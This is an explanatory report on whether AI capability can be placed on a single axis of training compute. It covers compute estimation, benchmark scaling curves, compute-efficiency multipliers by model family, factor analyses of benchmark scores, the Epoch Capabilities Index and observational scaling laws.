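# Low-dimensional capability factors, compute efficiency by model family, and the case for a single capability axis

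## What does it mean to measure AI capability by training compute?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Models with more training compute tend to do better on tests, and the improvement is regular enough that many forecasters use compute as a scale of capability, estimating roughly what an existing or planned model can do from its training compute. But some developers get more capability from the same compute than others. Whether every AI system fits on one such scale depends on what those differences look like and on whether capability is a single quantity.

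Nearly all the evidence comes from language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and "7B" in a model's name means it has seven billion of them.

### Counting the operations

To process one token, a network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, the calculation of how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass and so adds four more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the resulting rule of thumb:

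training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained every size of the model on 2 trillion tokens. For the 7B model, six times 7 × 10^9 parameters times 2 × 10^12 tokens gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of such figures, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 6,000 times as much.

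The rule needs adjusting for designs such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts only the active parameters for these models. When developers don't publish parameter or token counts, as many don't, Epoch AI estimates compute from the type of chip and the length of the training run. Its 90% ranges extend a factor of 3 either way for estimates it marks "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative", which includes GPT-4. When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's test scores. It warns users to exclude those entries from any study of how scores depend on compute, because their compute figures were themselves derived from scores.

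The usual count of training compute also misses some relevant compute. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system. In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating a large "teacher", but the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The student therefore looks more efficient than it would if that compute were included. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reward models among the uses of compute that existing measures overlook.

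### From compute to test scores

A compute scaling law is an equation that relates training compute to performance. Kaplan and colleagues measured performance as loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in text outside its training set. They found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, if compute is divided well between model size and data. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Within wide limits, the network's depth and width made little difference. For one type of network and one body of text, a single measure of scale therefore nearly determined the loss, which is much of the reason for compute's appeal as a capability axis.

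Most people outside the field have little interest in loss and want to know what a model can do. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by the share a model gets right. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The cleanest way to see how a benchmark score depends on compute is to compare models within one family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trains with much the same recipe. The four sizes of Llama 2 are one such family. In the table, the compute figures come from the rule above and the MMLU scores come from Touvron and colleagues.

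| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Logit of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3% | −0.19 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| Llama-2 34B | 4.1 × 10^23 | 62.6% | 0.52 |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% | 0.80 |

Scores like these cannot keep rising in a straight line, because they stop at 100%. Over a wide enough range, they follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, because benchmark questions vary in difficulty. A model too weak for nearly all the questions gains little from extra compute. Its score climbs quickly once it reaches the level where most of the questions lie, then slows when only the hardest remain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to justify using a sigmoid, the standard equation for an S-curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute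 for LLMs* (2025) fits the same shape to pass rates in reinforcement learning, where a model trains by trial and reward.

Scores on an S-curve are hard to compare across models because a ten-point gain takes a larger proportional increase in compute near the top than in the middle. Converting the scores to logits turns the curve into a straight line. For a score p, written as a fraction, the logit is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It equals zero at 50% and grows without limit as p nears 1. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the slope of that line from 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. With developer and release period held fixed, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the logit, which would lift a model from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%. In the Llama-2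 table, ten times the compute adds 0.98. The logit there rises faster between the two smallest models than between the larger ones, so the straight line is an approximation even within one family.

The plain logit also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, which is often untrue. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. *Universal scaling law* (2026) handles guessing by replacing p in the numerator with p − a, where a is the floor. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a curve that stays flat at a floor until an "emergence point", then rises along a sigmoid to a ceiling that may be below 100%. The assumed floor or ceiling matters most for models that score near it, where a small change can shift the implied capability considerably.

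### Effective compute

Training a model with a given number of FLOP produces more capability today than it did ten years ago, because researchers have found better algorithms and data. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms and data, so the result is still measured in FLOP. If a new method reaches the same result as an old one with half the operations, the factor is two.

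The idea predates large language models. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it did originally. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They modeled each model's "effective" parameters and "effective" data as growing exponentially with its year of publication, put both into a scaling law for loss, and fitted it to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction per year.

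Forecasters want a single axis because they can project compute, and have no comparable way to project capability directly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. Each factor has its own trend, and their growth rates add. Once forecasters have decided how much effective compute a milestone requires, they can calculate its date from these trends, which is how takeoff models get from investment to automation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets that requirement by extrapolating "time horizons", the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Whitfill,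 Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also treat the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and ask what happens to it if compute grows more slowly. These forecasts all need a dependable link between a model's position on the axis and what it can do.

### The strict claim and an early test

The strict single-axis claim is that training compute alone determines a model's capability. If so, two models trained with equal compute should have equal abilities, whoever trained them, and one curve per benchmark should fit every model family.

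David Owen fitted such curves in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which later papers cite as Owen (2024). The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute, on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then converted that loss into "scaled compute", the compute that would reach the same loss with an ideal split between parameters and data. A model far too large for its training set therefore has less scaled compute than actual compute. He fitted one S-curve to the models from all families, and tested it by leaving out the models with the most compute and predicting their performance from the rest.

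Predictions of overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Individual BIG-Bench tasks were less predictable. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, and when every model so far had done badly on a task, it was hard to predict when scores would jump.

An average error of six points is good for a method that ignores who trained the model, which makes the strict claim attractive, but it is coarse as a measurement of compute. Llama-2's MMLU score rose by 23.6 points over a tenfold increase in compute, so over that range six points correspond to a factor of about 1.8. One family could be nearly twice as efficient as another, and the difference would still be within the average error. Owen's method also could not account for such a difference when estimating loss, because it used the same conversion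 from parameters and tokens for every model, whatever the quality of its data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that the study pooled families despite possible differences in their compute efficiency. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) later predicted accuracy to within 3 points on average for training runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. Pooling may explain some of the difference between the two errors, but the studies also used different benchmarks and extrapolated over different distances.

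### The adjusted claim and what it requires

The obvious repair is to give each family its own constant. On the adjusted single-axis claim, training compute fixes capability once it has been multiplied by one number per family, the compute multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that a reference family would need three times the compute to match. In symbols, with k for the slope, b for the reference family's starting level and m for the multiplier:

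capability = k × log(m × compute) + b = k × log(compute) + (b + k × log m)

A model family's compute-efficiency multiplier shifts its line on a plot of capability against log compute without changing the slope, so the lines for all families must be parallel. Mertens and colleagues build their regression this way, with a fixed shift in the logit for each developer. At their slope of 0.79, a shift of 0.24 has the same effect as doubling compute. Ruan and colleagues start from a less restrictive equation, in which each family has its own slope and intercept.

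If slopes differ between families, the multiplier depends on where one measures it. Suppose two families are level at 10^22 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 to the logit for one and 1.0 for the other. The slower family needs 3.2 times as much compute to match a model the other trained with 10^24 FLOP, and ten times as much to match one trained with 10^26. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that the savings in their own estimates of algorithmic progress might be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they assume otherwise because they lack the data to check. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried equations in which the scaling exponents vary, and these predicted unseen models almost as well as the version they chose, so their data fit a constant multiplier but don't rule out a changing one.

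The multiplier must also be the same for every capability. Training heavily on program code might raise programming scores as much as five times the compute would, without raising history scores. The tables in Touvron and colleagues include a small example of this problem. Llama-1 13B, trained on 1 trillion tokens, used 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly less than Llama-2 7B. The Llama-1 model scored higher on MMLU (46.9% to 45.3%) but lower on mathematics (10.9% to 14.6%). A single multiplier between the two families would put the same model ahead on both tests. One pair of models is weak evidence, but larger and more systematic reversals would refute the adjusted claim.

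Both conditions assume that "capability" in the equation is a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues make this assumption explicit in the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for comparing AI systems. Each AI model gets one capability value, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a steepness, and the expected score is a sigmoid of steepness × (capability − difficulty). They acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture what models can do, and use one for simplicity. If it did capture everything, the previous condition would follow automatically, since two models with the same value would get the same score on every benchmark. In practice, the fit leaves some variation in scores unexplained, and some of that variation may reflect a model family's special strengths.

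Researchers can test these requirements separately because each needs different data. To compare slopes, they need several model sizes from each family, with known compute. To find out whether an advantage carries over from one skill to another, they need compute figures and separate scores for each skill. The assumption that one number can summarize each model's capability is the easiest to test, because it requires only a table of each model's benchmark scores, without compute figures. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models.

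## How many dimensions do benchmark scores have?

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In this invented example, five models have scores on three benchmarks, and the last two columns contain the PCA results.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | PC-1 | PC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 24 | 30 | −34.6 | −4.9 |
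| B | 58 | 25 | 37 | −17.3 | 9.8 |
| C | 60 | 38 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 62 | 53 | 65 | 17.3 | −9.8 |
| E | 84 | 60 | 66 | 34.6 | 4.9 |

The first step is to subtract each benchmark's average, which is 60 for knowledge, 40 for mathematics and 50 for coding. Every score then becomes a distance from the average. Model B is 2 points below average in knowledge, 15 below in mathematics and 13 below in coding. The squares of all fifteen distances add up to 3,268, which is the total variation in the table. When benchmarks have different units or very different spreads, analysts also divide each column by its standard deviation, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores vary more.

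PCA then combines each model's three distances into a single number, using one weight per benchmark. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, and PCA finds the weights that make the resulting numbers vary most between models. Here the best weights are all 0.577, so Model B's PC-1 value is 0.577 × (−2 − 15 − 13), or −17.3. The squares of the five models' PC-1 values add up to 3,000, so PC-1 captures 92% of the variation.

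To find PC-2, we repeat the search on the variation that PC-1 doesn't capture. The best weights are 0.816 for knowledge and −0.408 each for mathematics and coding, so a model has a high PC-2 if its knowledge score is higher than its other two scores would suggest. PC-2 captures another 7% of the variation. PC-3, which contrasts mathematics with coding, captures the last 1%.

With PC-1 alone, model B's estimated scores are 50, 30 and 40, each 10 points below the benchmark's average. Its actual scores are 58, 25 and 37. Adding PC-2 changes the estimates to 58, 26 and 36. One number per model approximates this table fairly well, and two numbers reproduce it almost exactly.

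### Factor analysis

PCA tries to capture all the variation in a table, including luck. A short benchmark gives noisy scores, and PCA may spend a whole component on that noise. Factor analysis avoids this by splitting each score into a part that benchmarks share and a part that belongs to one benchmark alone. With a single factor, and with every column rescaled to the same spread, the equation is:

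score of a model on a benchmark = benchmark's loading × model's factor value + unique part

A benchmark's unique part contains measurement error and any skill that only that benchmark tests. Factor analysis assumes that the unique parts of different benchmarks are unrelated, so any correlation between two benchmarks must come from the factor. That correlation equals the product of their loadings, so two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the first benchmark's scores, and the unique part accounts for the other 19%. Fitting the model means finding the loadings whose products come closest to the correlations in the data.

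The choice of method often makes little difference to the first dimension. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) used both methods to compute a general factor for 1,232 models, and the two versions correlated at 0.99. But when *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to 60 models and 44 tasks, the results matched poorly beyond the first dimension, and several principal components depended mostly on a single task.

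When factor analysis uses more than one factor, the published percentages of variance also depend on how analysts "rotate" the factors. Many different sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well, so analysts choose a rotation in which each benchmark loads mainly on one factor. Rotation redistributes variance among the factors, so a table with one dominant dimension can come out as three factors of similar size that correlate with each other.

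### Counting the dimensions

The simplest way to count dimensions is to add components until they capture a chosen share of the variance, such as 85%. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the shares depend on the size of the table. Even if eight benchmarks had nothing in common, the top three components would capture at least three-eighths of the variance.

Parallel analysis compares the real table with many tables of the same shape, filled with unrelated random numbers. The same analysis is run on each. Even the random tables yield some large components, because a limited number of rows always produces some correlations by chance. Analysts keep a component from the real table only if it is larger than its counterpart in nearly all the random tables, typically 95%.

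*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations of recent models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. Each benchmark is rescaled to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12. The first component has a variance of 9.53, or 79.4% of the total, which is above the threshold of 1.79 from random tables. The second has a variance of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis keeps one dimension.

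An older method, Kaiser's rule, keeps every component with a variance above 1, the variance of a single benchmark. This is often too lenient in small samples, because tables of random scores also produce components above 1. Parallel analysis can be too strict. With fewer models, chance correlations are larger and the threshold rises, so a small but real dimension may not clear it. When a component fails the test, the data can't distinguish it from noise, but it may still be real.

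### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests. It identified three factors using the Hull method, which balances fit against complexity. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, language modeling (predicting the next token) for 31% and reasoning for 17%. Together they accounted for 82%, since the individual figures are rounded. The paper concluded that language-model capabilities "are not monolithic".

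The three factors explain similar shares of the variance partly because they were rotated. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so a single unrotated component would capture more than half the variance. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two large versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while the next-best model scored 1.0 and most of the rest scored slightly below zero. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the fit somewhat poor, although a second, Bayesian method produced much the same three factors.

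Later that year, Ilić reached the opposite conclusion using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. One factor accounted for 85% of the variance across 22 tests. Parallel analysis suggested keeping two factors, but Ilić rejected the second because it added less than two percentage points of explained variance and correlated at 0.8 with the first. A separate analysis of 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, also found one factor that accounted for 85% of the variance.

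The general factor's share fell to 66% in a revised analysis that Ilić and Gilles Gignac published in 2024, which used 591 models and a changed set of 12 tests. Parallel analysis now suggested a single dimension, but a statistical model with only one factor fitted the correlations badly. They got an acceptable fit by adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between a few closely related tests.

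Ruan and colleagues ran PCA on the scores of 77 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component, PC-1, captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three together captured about 97%. PC-1 was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, PC-2 gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and PC-3 mainly reflected programming.

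### The 2025 and 2026 studies

The dominant dimension persists in newer and stronger models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so each shared at least 58% of its variance with the factor. Their scores came from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organization, as did Zhu's, so the two results agree partly because their datasets overlap.

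Two other analyses kept more dimensions. Maimon and colleagues extracted eight factors from their 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, specialized knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number of factors using Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold for total variance. The eight factors reappeared when they removed 30% of the models at random, which suggests the factors are not just noise. Some are weak, however, and no task has a loading above 0.38 on the one they call social and ethical judgment. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compares statistical models with one to twelve latent abilities and selects the model with four. One of the four abilities is tied to HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, and two other commonsense tests align mostly with the same ability.

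Epoch AI tested this more directly by correlating 15 benchmarks from its database in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was only somewhat higher for benchmarks in the same subject category (0.79) than for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68).

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

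The pairwise correlations are Epoch AI's reason for publishing a single index. To build one, it has to deal with a table that is mostly empty, because developers and testers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills only 19% of the cells. In symbols, with C for capability, D for difficulty and α for steepness, their sigmoid equation is:

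score = σ(α(C − D))

The sigmoid σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 2, the equation predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

Converting the score to a logit turns the right-hand side into αC − αD, a straight line in C. The index is therefore close to a one-factor analysis of logits, with α as the loading. Its advantage is that it works even when no model has a score on every benchmark. If an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, a third model with scores on benchmarks from both can connect them. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores because such models do little to connect the others.

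The computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that minimize the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. Only differences between C and D affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The public index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful on this scale.

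A single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. The average R², the share of variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures probably overstate how well the equation would predict new scores, because it was fitted to the same scores it was tested on, with about 250 adjustable parameters for 1,324 data points.

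The index also hides unusual profiles by design. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 can have a mathematics ECI of 160, which means it does mathematics as well as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

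### Why the counts differ

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the count.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | How they chose the number | Dimensions kept | Share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 33%, after rotation |
| Ilić (2023) | 1,232 | 22 | Several rules and judgment | 1 | 85% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Share of variance | 3 | Nearly 80% |
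| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% threshold | 8 | Not comparable, after rotation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 79% |

Ruan and colleagues describe three dimensions and Zhu describes one, even though their first components are almost the same size. Part of this disagreement is only about the rule for how many components to count. Ruan and colleagues could have stopped at PC-1 if they had asked only which component dominates.

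The choice of benchmarks has a larger effect. If a table contains the same test twenty times under different names, the first component will capture nearly all the variance. Ilić's 2023 battery came close to this, with 19 of its 22 tests taken from MMLU. In the 2024 version, three composite tests of factual knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, while two tests built from elementary mathematics questions correlated at 0.35. The mathematics tests had only 51 and 41 questions, so measurement error probably accounts for some of that gap. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, included several direct measures of next-token prediction. Training a model to follow instructions tends to make it worse at that task and better at reasoning, so including both kinds of test helps produce separate factors.

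The choice of models matters too, and a large sample can be less varied than it looks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) points out that most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models. A thousand variants of Llama provide much less evidence about how abilities can combine than a thousand independently trained models would.

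Missing scores are another problem, because ordinary PCA needs a complete table. Ruan and colleagues had to estimate less than 1% of their scores, but the data behind the ECI have far more gaps. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, and fills each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. PC-1 captures only about 50% of the variance, and a second component, which separates Anthropic's Claude models from most others, only just exceeds the parallel-analysis threshold. The 50% is hard to compare with the 75% to 85% from nearly complete tables, because filling the gaps may have weakened real correlations or created false ones.

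### The effect of release dates

Benchmarks also correlate more strongly when the models span many years. Suppose a score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to the benchmark, and that the specific skills are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. If the models span many years and their general ability has a standard deviation of 3, two benchmarks correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the models are all from the same few months and their general ability has a standard deviation of only 1, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, even though the specific skills vary just as much.

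Epoch AI describes this effect in its own correlations. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Its Fiction.liveBench data cover only models released since December 2024, so their ranking can differ more from one benchmark to another.

Zhu tried to measure how much of the general factor is progress over time. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in models' values on the factor. Zhu then removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis with three factors. The first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the estimated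 drop rose to 24 points. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes a similar correction for model size.

Whether to correct for the trend over time depends on the comparison. Newer models really are better, so the correction removes real differences in capability, and someone comparing GPT-2 with GPT-5 would want to keep them. The trend doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month, because specialized strengths make up more of the difference between them.

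Even a large first component can leave sizable errors on individual benchmarks. If a factor captures 80% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, the typical prediction error is √0.2, or about 45%, of the standard deviation across models. If that standard deviation is 20 points, the typical error is about 9 points, which can reverse the order of two models with similar scores but matters little for models 50 points apart.

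### Do the smaller dimensions help with prediction?

A dimension that reflects a real ability should help predict scores left out of the analysis, and testing this doesn't require choosing a threshold. Zhu ran this test on the same 96 configurations for which parallel analysis kept one dimension. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools. Each prediction was based on the other eleven benchmarks, first using only their average and then using three factors.

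The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the target scores, and the three factors for 81%. The improvement is small but larger than chance would explain, and it was clear in three of the four benchmarks individually. The three factors also did better on seven of the eight remaining benchmarks. These results come from linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate. With decision-tree methods, the average did better than the factors. On balance, the results support more than one dimension in data where parallel analysis found only one, but the extra dimensions add little to an average of many benchmarks.

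Krumdick and colleagues have better data for this purpose. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks under a single procedure, so no scores are missing. Their statistical model gives each AI model one general ability that affects every question, plus several abilities that matter more for some questions than for others. From an AI model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, the statistical model predicted scores on 112 tasks that the AI model had not yet attempted. The average error was below 7%, and it fell below 6% with 128 questions. Versions with only one ability did worse. The main analysis excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

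A four-axis version of the ECI, from August 2026, applies the same idea to Epoch AI's kind of data. Each model has four abilities, and each benchmark has four loadings that determine how much each ability counts toward its score. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every ability instead of a single best estimate. The four axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version. Some of the improvement may come from including several levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the reverse pattern, and a single axis can't represent both.

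The four axes are also less certain than the improvement in prediction might suggest. Only 6% of the table has scores, and many combinations of abilities and loadings fit those scores equally well. Repeated runs settled on different axes until the analysis also assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that each new release in a model series probably improves on the last. Four runs out of ten still placed the human levels and some older models differently. The axis for older question-answering tests depends heavily on which models took them. The benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores from models released after mid-2024, so current models' positions on it come from the assumptions and not from their test results.

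## How do observational scaling laws link these dimensions to compute?

Observational scaling laws estimate how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level on each dimension, which PCA of benchmark scores can't show. They use existing public models from many families, whereas an ordinary scaling law requires one series of models trained at different sizes, which few researchers can afford. Ruan and colleagues introduced the method, using the same base models and eight benchmarks as in their PCA.

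### Three equations

The method gives each model a capability vector S, which is a list of numbers. Here the numbers are the model's values on PC-1, PC-2 and PC-3. Three equations connect S to benchmark scores, to compute and to new tasks:

- **Benchmark equation:** B_i ≈ γ_i · S. A model's score on benchmark i is a weighted sum of its capabilities.
- **Compute equation:** S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f. Within family f, each capability changes in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C.
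- **Task equation:** logit(Y) ≈ β · S + α. The logit of a model's score Y on a new task is a weighted sum of its capabilities, plus a constant.

The dot means multiplying each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adding the results. PCA supplies the weights γ_i, so anyone with a model's benchmark scores can calculate its S, even if the developer hasn't disclosed the model's compute.

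Only the compute equation has a subscript f. The method's main assumption is that the other two equations have the same weights for every family. If two models have the same S, they should do equally well on any new task, regardless of who trained them or how much compute was used. Families can differ only in how their models' capabilities depend on compute.

Substituting the compute equation into the task equation gives:

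logit(Y) ≈ (β · θ_f) log C + (β · ν_f + α)

For one family, everything in brackets is a fixed number, so the equation reduces to the familiar straight line between the logit of a score and log compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that the task equation has the same S-shaped form as the curves David Owen fitted to pooled families, with capabilities in place of scale.

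### The algorithm and equivalent compute

Ruan and colleagues fit the equations in five steps:

1. Fill in the few missing benchmark scores. Start with the benchmark's average, run PCA, replace the guess with the value that PC-1 implies, and repeat until the guesses stop changing.
2. Run PCA on the completed table and keep each model's values on the first three components.
3. Fit the task equation to models with known scores on the new task. The curve can have a floor of up to 20%, though the best floor was usually zero.
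4. Choose a reference family and fit a straight line, w log C + b, between its models' fitted logits on the task and their log compute.
5. For any other model, find the compute at which the reference family's line reaches that model's fitted logit P. In symbols, log(equivalent compute) = (P − b)/w.

The reference family is Llama-2, so the last step gives each model a "Llama-2-equivalent" compute value, which is the training compute a Llama-2 model would need to match that model on the task.

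As an example, take Qwen1.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The task equation here is for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K itself out of the predictors, so seven benchmarks remain. They also published the equation with the three components multiplied out, which leaves one weight per benchmark:

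| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Qwen1.5-7B's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 5.03 | 0.620 | 3.12 |
| ARC-C | School science | 2.04 | 0.542 | 1.11 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | −0.10 | 0.785 | −0.08 |
| Winogrande | Commonsense | 0.96 | 0.713 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 1.75 | 0.511 | 0.89 |
| XWinograd | Commonsense in several languages | −2.39 | 0.752 | −1.80 |
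| HumanEval | Programming | 2.58 | 0.348 | 0.90 |
| Constant | | | | −4.77 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.05** |

A logit of 0.05 means a predicted score of 51%. With compute measured in units of 10^21 FLOP, the Llama-2 line for this task is 2.04 × log10(compute) − 5.53, which reaches 0.05 at 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Qwen1.5-7B was trained with about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so by this measure Llama-2 would need 3.2 times as much compute to match it.

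The benchmarks are strongly correlated, so the fit can offset a large weight on one of them with a negative weight on another. The negative weight on XWinograd therefore doesn't mean that skill in several languages makes a model worse at mathematics.

Equivalent compute is expressed in FLOP, but its values depend on a calibration over a narrow range. The Llama-2 line is fitted to three models, the largest of which used ten times the compute of the smallest. Ruan and colleagues plot other models on an equivalent-compute axis that runs from about 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP, so most of that axis lies outside the Llama-2 range. A small error in the line's slope becomes a large error in equivalent compute at either end. This error would not affect predicted scores, because it stretches or compresses the axis without changing the order of the models.

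The scale also lets researchers express other improvements, such as better prompting, in units of compute. With direct prompting, a model needs about 4 × 10^24 Llama-2-equivalent FLOP to score 30% on GSM8K. With chain-of-thought prompting, it needs about 2 × 10^23, or one-twentieth as much. The ratio varies with the target score because the chain-of-thought curve is steeper. A model's position on a capability scale therefore depends on how people prompt it, even though its training compute is fixed.

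### How straight are the family lines?

Ruan and colleagues checked the compute equation for PC-1 in 12 model families, estimating compute from parameter counts and training tokens. Straight lines fit well, with R² ranging from 0.94 for Falcon to almost 1.00 for Llama-2.

PC-1 also follows compute more consistently than some individual benchmarks. Across families, the average R² was 0.96 for Winogrande but only 0.71 for MMLU, because weak models score near chance on MMLU until they become much stronger. OPT, an early family from Meta, stayed between 25% and 27% on MMLU as its compute rose 500-fold, while its HellaSwag score rose from 31% to 76%. PC-1 combines benchmarks that are informative at different capability levels, so it keeps rising when one of them is stuck at chance or near its maximum.

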